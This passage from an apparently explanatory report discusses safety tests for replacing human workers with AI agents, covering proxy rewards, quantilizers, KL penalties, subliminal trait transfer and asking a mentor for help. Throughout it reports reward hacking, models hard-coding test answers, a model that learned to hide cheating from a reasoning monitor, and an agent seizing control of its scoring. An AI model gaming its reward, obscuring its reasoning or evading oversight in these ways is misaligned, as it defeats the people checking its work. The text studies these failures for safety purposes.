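Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxies in five simulated tasks. Besides the traffic task, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, and a blood-glucose simulator whose proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the chatbot task, a small reward model was the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. In the fifth task, a robot waters tomatoes and gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The two columns on the right show the results with chi-squared penalties.

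| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | the same |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy fell well below its baseline. Every median was above the baseline when the penalty was on situations and actions, but the penalty on action probabilities failed to improve on the baseline in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

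These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a company with only a proxy can't do. In the traffic task, choosing a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as using no penalty.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, start from the same definition. Instead of penalising departures from the baseline, they consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. If $g$ is the candidate's proxy gain in standard deviations, its true gain in the worst case, also in standard deviations, is

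$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This bound is tighter than the 2024 one. At the support desk, it guarantees that the thorough agent solves 8.25 percentage points more problems, which is exactly its true gain. For the hasty agent, it allows a loss of 14 points instead of 16.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same five tasks. In the worst-case columns the baseline scores zero, and higher is better.

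| Task | 2024 method, worst case | 2026 method, worst case | Baseline, true reward | 2024 method, true reward | 2026 method, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Chatbot | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
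| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

In all five tasks, the 2026 method improves the worst case, often by a large factor, and its true reward is higher than the baseline's. But every worst-case score is below zero, so a company that applied the safe rule to these scores would keep the baseline each time, even though the 2026 policy was better. The scores also leave out situations that the baseline never reached, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

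Knowing more about the true reward makes the worst case less pessimistic. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer can list, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst case then rose above zero, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. But in each task, the designer's list had left out one feature of the actual true reward. When Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the actual true reward's features, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee of an improvement therefore depended on listing the right features.

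### Estimating the correlation

Both bounds need a value for r, and a wrong value can reverse the conclusion. If the support company assumed a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.77, it would certify the hasty agent as an improvement under the 2026 formula.

Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the baseline's work, then computing the correlation and its confidence interval. If the company phoned the customers behind 100 tickets and found a correlation of 0.77, a standard formula would give a 95% lower bound of about 0.70. With 1,000 tickets, the bound would be about 0.75.

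But a company that can find out whether problems are solved should check the agent's own tickets and run the safety test on the true reward. The correlation is useful when this isn't possible, for example because the true outcome takes a year to appear or the agent can't yet work unsupervised. The correlation then has to be estimated from older records, and it may have changed since.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues tried values of r between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score, so the chosen r isn't an estimate of the real correlation. In the glucose task they chose 0.9, and every value from 0.1 to 0.6 produced a policy whose true reward was below the baseline's. In theory a lower r should be more cautious, because it penalises departures from the baseline more heavily. The poor results probably come from errors in training or in the estimated divergence,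 since a neural network has to learn how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the baseline does.

Even a good estimate of r describes only ordinary behaviour under the baseline. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes several ways a measure can fail once someone optimises for it. The failure that is hardest to detect in advance occurs when something works against the measure, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and an optimiser that would exploit the measure may not appear until it is powerful enough to succeed.

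### A limit on harms that nobody has listed

One kind of protection needs no correct reward and no correlation. Let $\tau$ be a complete trajectory, including everything that happens as a result of the agent's actions, and let $H(\tau)\ge 0$ be any harm at all. If the candidate never makes any trajectory more than $c$ times as likely as the baseline does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}[H]=\sum_\tau P_c(\tau)\,H(\tau)\;\le\;\sum_\tau c\,P_b(\tau)\,H(\tau)=c\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[H].$$

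The expected harm is at most $c$ times the baseline's, even if nobody measures the harm or thinks of it beforehand. The likelihood-ratio cap described earlier provides such a limit if it applies to the whole trajectory.

This limit is most useful for rare harms. If the support desk gives dangerous advice on one ticket in 100,000, a new policy with c = 5 gives it on at most one in 20,000. Showing this by direct testing would take about 60,000 tickets without a failure. The limit is much weaker for common failures. The baseline leaves 24% of problems unsolved, and five times that is more than 100%, so the limit doesn't restrict how many problems the new policy leaves unsolved.

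The guarantee also allows harm to rise to a multiple of what the baseline already does, so on its own it can't show that a new policy is at least as good as the baseline. Like importance weighting, it requires people to respond to a given action in the same way under both policies, which may not hold once fraudsters learn that a shop has stopped checking.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based a method on this idea in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and has no incentive to avoid causing a crash. Taylor proposed replacing such a maximiser with a quantilizer, which ranks the baseline's possible actions by the proxy reward and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the baseline's probability.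 It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the baseline takes it.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $c=1/q$. For example, a support agent could draft 100 replies using the baseline policy, score them and send one of the top ten at random. Any particular reply is then at most ten times as likely as under the baseline. If the agent always sent the highest-scoring reply, a reply could be up to 100 times as likely.

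Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. If the proxy misses harm that costs the baseline $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy performance minus $k/q$. Suppose the hidden harm costs $0.20 per ticket under the baseline and $q$ is 0.1. Under the quantilizer, that harm can rise to at most $2 per ticket, an increase of $1.80. If the top tenth of replies scores $3 higher on the proxy than the baseline's average, the quantilizer is at least $1.20 per ticket better by the true reward, so it satisfies the safe rule. With $q$ at 0.01, the harm could increase by up to $19.80, so the top hundredth of replies would have to beat the baseline's average proxy score by more than that to guarantee an improvement.

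Of all strategies, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee against this kind of hidden harm. A strategy that takes even one action the baseline never takes has no guarantee, because nothing limits how harmful that action might be.

The company still has to supply $k$, the baseline's average hidden harm, which by definition it hasn't measured. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization as appealing because it can make a class of actions safe without anyone having to trust any single action, but leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, also leaves open when such an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

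Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good the proxy can leave out. Suppose the approver's replies contain reassurance that keeps some customers from leaving, and the proxy doesn't measure this benefit. The baseline's unmeasured benefits and harms may cancel out, so that $k$ looks small. A quantilizer that selects for fast closing could drop the reassuring replies and keep the harmful ones. If neither the unmeasured good nor the unmeasured harm has an upper limit, only copying the baseline exactly has any guarantee.

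In experiments, quantilizers avoided the worst results but seldom beat the baseline. Carey trained them on people's recorded play in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading proxy. In the pinball game, a program can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Quantilizers outperformed ordinary reward maximisers in all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation of the recorded play in only one task, a hopping robot, and only with $q$ at 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse. Because the programs learned to imitate the best recordings instead of sampling from them exactly, the limit of $1/q$ held only approximately.

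### From one action to a whole task

A quantilizer's limit on each action multiplies over a task, as the likelihood-ratio cap does. To keep $c$ at 2 over 50 actions, the agent may make each action at most 1.4% more likely than the baseline does. The quantilizer could then discard only the lowest-scoring 1.4% of the baseline's probability at each step, which leaves little room for improvement. Choosing among complete plans avoids this multiplication. If the agent can draft 100 complete solutions in a sandbox and submit one of the top ten, the limit is 10 for the whole task.

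The same arithmetic applies when a company drops an approval step. If the approver accepts a proposed action with probability $h$, removing approval makes that action at most $1/h$ times as likely. Suppose the approver would accept each action the agent might propose with a probability of at least 97%. Removing approval then multiplies any expected harm over a 50-action task by at most 4.6. That could be acceptable for harms that are now very rare.

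An average approval rate of 97% isn't enough to justify removing approval, though. If the approver accepts a command to delete a database one time in 100, removing approval can make the deletion 100 times as likely, and if the approver always refuses, the increase has no limit. The bound therefore supports removing approval only for actions that approvers almost never reject. Applying it doesn't require scoring the agent's work.

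### Separate limits on harm

A company can also use Seldonian constraints, which require the agent to stay within a limit on each harm the company measures. The support desk could limit the share of customers who report in a follow-up survey that their problem remains. This would help, but each constraint covers only one harm, and its measure can be wrong too. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

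Suppose 40% of customers with a solved problem answer the survey, but only 10% of those who gave up do. The survey would show 93% of problems solved under the current arrangement and 88% under the hasty agent. The real fall of 11 percentage points would look like a fall of less than 5.

A measure of harm can also stop working when developers train against it. Liu and colleagues note that language models sometimes pass automatic tests of their code by hard-coding the answers instead of solving the problem. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed such cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions, and it still cheated often.

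A company that limited only the cheating visible in the model's reasoning could have approved that model. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Their result is a reason for a safety test to include at least one measure of harm that is never used in training.

### Several measures at once

The company could instead score the agent on several measures and require an improvement on every one. A policy that exploits a flaw in one measure may then fail on another. The hasty agent would probably do badly if the company also counted customers who open a second ticket about the same problem.

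Combining measures helps less when they share a flaw. In the chatbot task, Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble, which combines several reward models. The ensemble had the highest proxy score, but it raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for their own method and 16.51 for the 2024 method. At the support desk, closing rates, repeat tickets and customer ratings all miss the customer who gives up, says nothing and cancels the subscription a few months later. An agent could improve on all three measures by making more customers give up.

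## When the baseline itself is subtly unsafe

Premise 1 is that the baseline is acceptable. A safety test can't establish this, because it uses the baseline as its standard. Methods that keep a new policy close to the baseline can help preserve the baseline's faults.

### Three meanings of a safe baseline

A company may call its baseline safe because people have worked that way for years and remember no serious trouble. It may also mean that the baseline is acceptable on average, with an error rate below some limit, or that it is free of unacceptable outcomes, such as sending one customer's bank details to another. A familiar process can have a high error rate that nobody has measured, and one with a low error rate can still occasionally leak bank details.

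High Confidence Policy Improvement requires a familiar baseline but not a good one, because it guarantees only that the replacement is probably no worse. SPIBB's theorem doesn't require a good baseline either. But SPIBB copies the baseline where records are scarce, so its users rely on the baseline being acceptable in the situations they know least about.

*Conformal Policy Control* requires a baseline whose average loss, its true risk, is no higher than the tolerance α. Beyond that, "any baseline whose risk the practitioner is willing to accept will do", even one that picks actions uniformly at random. A user who knows little can set a high α, but the guarantee is then weaker. This requirement is reasonable when average loss is what matters. But a desk that leaks bank details once in 10,000 requests meets a 1% limit, and would still meet it if it leaked them 50 times as often.

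Some methods need a baseline that never causes the harm in question. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can defer to a human mentor. The agent will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, but this protects people only if they can trust the mentor not to cause it either. Limits on how much likelier a policy may make an outcome than the baseline does also work best with such a baseline. A limit of 50 times the baseline's rate allows no leaks of bank details if the baseline never leaks them, but it may allow a serious number if the baseline leaks them very rarely, and it is often impossible to tell from the records which is true.

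### Four kinds of hidden fault

Some harms are too rare to appear in the records. If the desk leaks bank details once in 10,000 requests, the chance of no leak in 5,000 requests is

$$(1-0.0001)^{5000}\approx 61\%.$$

A new policy that may be 50 times as likely as the baseline to cause a leak could then cause one in every 200 requests. The clean record only rules out baseline leak rates above about one in 1,700, so the new policy's rate could be as high as about 3%. Importance weighting doesn't help, because it estimates a leak rate of zero for every candidate if no old record contains a leak. Direct trials would help, because if a candidate that leaks once in 200 requests handles 1,000 requests under audit, the auditors have a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one leak.

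Other harms are common, but the reward doesn't score them. Suppose the clerks save customers' identity documents in a folder that the whole company can open. Auditors check only whether each refund was right, so an agent that saves the documents there too gets full marks. An agent that deletes them gets no extra credit, and may even fail the test if deleting them makes it slightly worse at spotting repeat fraud. The baseline already does this harm, whereas in the last section's examples the candidate found a new way to exploit a bad measure.

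A fault may also appear only under unusual inputs. Suppose the clerk pays any claim that mentions a store manager's approval, because such claims have always been genuine. If only one claim in 20,000 mentions a manager, 5,000 records have a 22% chance of containing at least one, and nothing will look wrong with it. An agent trained on the clerk's decisions may learn the same habit. Once fraudsters discover it, 5% of claims may mention a manager. More records from the old mix of customers wouldn't reveal the fault. Testers would have to think of writing such claims themselves.

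Finally, a harm that is tolerable when a person does the work can become intolerable when an agent does far more of it. A clerk who handles 50 requests a day and leaks bank details once in 10,000 requests does so about once a year. An agent with the same leak rate that handles 100,000 requests a day leaks ten people's details every day, or 70 before a weekly audit. The agent still passes because the test compares averages per request and ignores the number of requests. The agent's errors may also be more alike, since every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake on the same kind of claim, while twenty clerks have different habits.

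### How a poor baseline lowers the bar

A bad baseline also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose an agent gets 85% of refunds right. It has at most a 5% chance of passing a valid test against a desk that gets 90% right, however much data the shop collects. But if the desk gets only 80% right, the agent has an even chance of passing a test based on Hoeffding's inequality after about 600 audited requests, and more data would make passing almost certain.

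Promoting the agent in the second case is still an improvement, and waiting for a 90% agent would leave customers with the 80% desk. But the pass isn't evidence that the agent is good. A shop that treats it that way might let the agent handle more requests or larger sums. If the baseline moves with each promotion, the 85% agent also becomes the standard for the next one.

A company that wants to give its agent more autonomy also has a reason to prefer a weak baseline. If it gives clerks 30 seconds per request instead of three minutes, their accuracy may fall from 90% to 80%, and the agent will pass without having improved. The company should measure the baseline under the staffing it would consider adequate. The dispute in Utah over how carefully physicians normally renew prescriptions shows how hard it can be to agree on what is adequate.

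### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted person

The penalties that keep a chatbot close to its starting point usually measure its distance from a base model trained to predict human text. Developers hope that a model that stays close to an imitation of people won't do things that people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can fail for a capable agent even if the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy.

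The KL divergence of a new policy $\pi_c$ from an imitator $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\sum_a \pi_c(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}.$$

This distance is infinite if the new policy ever does something that the imitator never does. If developers could measure the distance from the trusted person, any finite limit would rule out everything that person never does. But they can measure only the distance from the imitator. The imitator is trained to predict what the person did, and it can't safely assign zero probability to everything the person didn't happen to do.

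Suppose the clerk would never close a customer's account over a refund request, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in 10,000. A new policy that closes the account every time is infinitely far from the clerk, but its distance from the imitator is only ln 10,000, or about 9.2, so a limit of 10 would allow it. The likelihood-ratio cap is stricter. A cap of 50 times the imitator's probability would limit account closures to one in 200. The chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend is also much larger for this policy, 9,999 instead of 9.2. But all three measure distance from the imitator, so they can still allow some account closures even though the clerk would never make one.

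Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could describe how the trusted person acts. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The theorem shows that after an unprecedented event that a short program can describe, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed distance of the imitator. That distance depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward. It doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps working or how the trusted person would behave.

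For any program that describes the clerk, a slightly longer one describes someone who acts like the clerk until the millionth order and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until that order arrives, both programs fit the records equally well, so the records can't reduce the second program's weight relative to the first. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the second program keeps about a billionth of the first one's weight. Even so, a policy trained for reward can follow the second program every time for a total penalty of 30 × ln 2, or about 21, however many orders follow.

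More records barely help because, although they will include some simple events that had never happened before, other such events will remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also show that another common measure, total variation distance, does worse than KL. Even with a perfect copy of the trusted person, the only actions the new policy can make more likely under a limit on total variation are those that maximize the reward.

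The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can stay close to the imitator, but not that training will find such a policy or that the policy will do harm. The argument for danger also assumes that the reward is imperfect and that near-maximal reward is therefore risky. For example, a very capable agent might get the highest reward by taking control of how people score it.

### The silent teacher

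Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of the problem in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student, and the original model wrote the student's lines. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent's design guaranteed that its total KL divergence from the original model stayed within 10 or 20.

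With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns, and staying silent used almost none after that. With a limit of 10, it made the same change less completely.

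| Comparison | Share of conversations that GPT-3.5-turbo judged better |
|---|---|
| Untrained model against limit of 10 | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| Untrained model against limit of 20 | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| Limit of 10 against limit of 20 | 82.3% to 17.7% |

A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones when the limit was 10, and more frequent when it was 20.

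The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that training can find a simple, unhumanlike behaviour that the imitator hasn't ruled out, and keep it up with little divergence from the imitator. But silence was simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing the reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. It was also small, with three runs at a limit of 20 and four at a limit of 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The imitator in the theorem is also far more thorough than any real model.

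Even so, the argument applies directly to removing human approval, because a company that wants to keep an agent's behavior close to a clerk's has only a model that imitates the clerk, estimated from records.

### Traits that pass from model to model

The baseline may be a model, for instance when a company replaces one version of its agent with the next. Developers often train a new model on an older one's outputs, and this can pass on traits that nobody can see in those outputs.

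In 2025, Cloud and other researchers reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud's group found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and for some animals in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

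Agents can pass on more worrying traits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher agent biased toward a particular unsafe action carried out safe tasks that didn't call for it, and the records were cleaned with strict keyword filters. A student trained on those records still inherited the preference. The hidden signal can be concentrated in very little text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each token favoured a trait. For a tendency to give malicious responses, five tokens per output carried about 71% of the total.

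The effect is also fragile. It depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% under the instructions it had trained with, but only to 12.9% with no instructions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed for complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans", though the paper also introduces a stronger method.

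Subliminal learning is fragile, but measures that limit how much a model changes can strengthen it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is usually absent when developers train all the weights, but that LoRA and explicit penalties on change can both produce strong transfer. More training data also strengthened it. A developer who keeps a new model close to its starting point as a precaution could therefore make it more likely to inherit a hidden trait.

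A paired comparison usually reduces the data a safety test needs, but it can't detect a fault that the old and new models share. If both models pay every claim that mentions a manager, they get the same score on those claims and the measured difference is zero. Testing for one known trait may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's. Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, so it doesn't show that new versions usually inherit dangerous faults. But a company can't assume that filtering the old model's outputs has removed such faults.

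### Limits that don't depend on the baseline

An absolute limit on harm doesn't depend on how safe the baseline is, and it can account for scale. At 100,000 requests a day, a limit of one leak of bank details a month means a rate of at most one in 3 million requests. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes about 9 million requests without a leak, or 90 days of work at full volume.

For rare harms, the shop may not have enough data to show that even the baseline meets the limit. Because *Conformal Policy Control* adds a margin to its risk estimates, 5,000 clean records give the baseline an estimated risk of one in 5,001, above a limit of one in 10,000. The method then keeps the baseline, but its guarantee no longer applies. The shop would need 9,999 clean records for the baseline to pass, and more for any bolder policy.

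A limit also doesn't cover harms that nobody has listed, such as saving identity documents in an open folder. An agent that pays every claim mentioning a manager will stay within a limit on wrongful payouts as long as such claims are rare.

### Several baselines

Another remedy is to build several baselines and allow only what all of them support. Cohen and colleagues propose an ideal version, which they call a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible description of the trusted person, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two descriptions of the clerk remain plausible:

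| Action | First description | Second description | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Ask for a photograph | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Refuse | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask the clerk for help | | | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%, and the agent asks for help with the remaining 20%. If one of the plausible descriptions is correct, the pessimistic imitator is never more likely than the real clerk to take a given action. A policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the clerk and can't do anything the clerk never does. This solves the problem in the theorem, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task.

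A company could approximate it with a few separately trained models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The protection depends heavily on whether the models fail independently. If two models each allow a harmful action on 1% of requests, both would allow it on one request in 10,000 if their faults were independent, but on one in 200 if half of each model's faults also occurred in the other.

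Building the baselines from different base models should remove one source of shared faults. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for three animals between the unrelated OLMo and Qwen model families. In four of the six tests, the student named the animal less often than it had at the start, and in the other two the rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. But models from different families can still learn the same bad habit from the same clerks.

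### Doing nothing

Inaction is a poor baseline, even though an agent that does nothing can't leak anyone's bank details. A claims desk that never answers gets no honest claim right, so almost any agent would perform better. But it also makes no wrongful payments, which is too strict a standard for harm because no useful agent can match it.

Inaction works better as a fallback for particular actions. If the agent is unsure whether to close an account, leaving it open for a day usually does little harm. But stopping in the middle of a task can be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent that cancels an order and stops before issuing the refund leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. Cohen and colleagues also let their agent decline to act, but would prefer it to ask a person whenever one is available.

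### Asking a person in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and Hutter's agent considers just enough of the most probable models of the world to cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor's policy might earn more than this worst-case reward by a large enough margin, or when every policy might earn nothing.

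The proof uses the same kind of twin as the argument about imitators, but here it helps. For any event that has never happened, some model matches the true world until the event and predicts zero reward forever after. This model fits the records, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent takes it into account and avoids the event. Nobody has to define the event in advance or know that it would be bad.

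The agent has to be extremely pessimistic. Under the theorem, the chance that it causes the event is at most the share of belief it ignores divided by the initial weight of the twin model. If that weight is one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to ignore no more than one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter give no practical way to compute this threshold for a complex environment. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they don't limit the number of requests. The theorem also covers only events that have never happened before. If the clerks have already leaked someone's bank details, even if nobody noticed, the theorem doesn't protect against another leak.

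Later work does limit the number of requests. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of requests falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many regions that the agent never asks about most of them. In those regions it has to guess, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

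The result improves if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then ask for help only in situations unlike any it has already asked about. Over $T$ decisions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's falls toward zero, and the number of requests grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this growth rate to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and also guarantees that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when mistakes are permanent.

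For a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, these formulas give:

| Dimensions | Requests for help, 2024 bound | Requests for help, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

The share of decisions that need help falls over time, but very slowly. Under the 2025 bound, with ten dimensions, this share halves only when the number of decisions grows about four million times. Describing a customer's message probably takes far more than ten dimensions. These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of initial records could improve them considerably. But they also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is an unsolved problem.

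These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a flawed mentor weakens them. If the clerk causes an irreparable harm once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of avoiding it is 61% over 5,000 decisions and practically zero over a million. An agent that does nearly as well as this clerk meets the guarantee but will still almost certainly cause the harm over a million decisions. Plaut and colleagues suggested in 2024 that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

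In both lines of work, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's proposal. This matters because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a person may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have thought to take themselves. A clerk who would never send bank details to a stranger might still approve ten harmless-looking steps that have the same result. So in an unfamiliar case, the shop should ask the clerk what to do before showing them the agent's plan.
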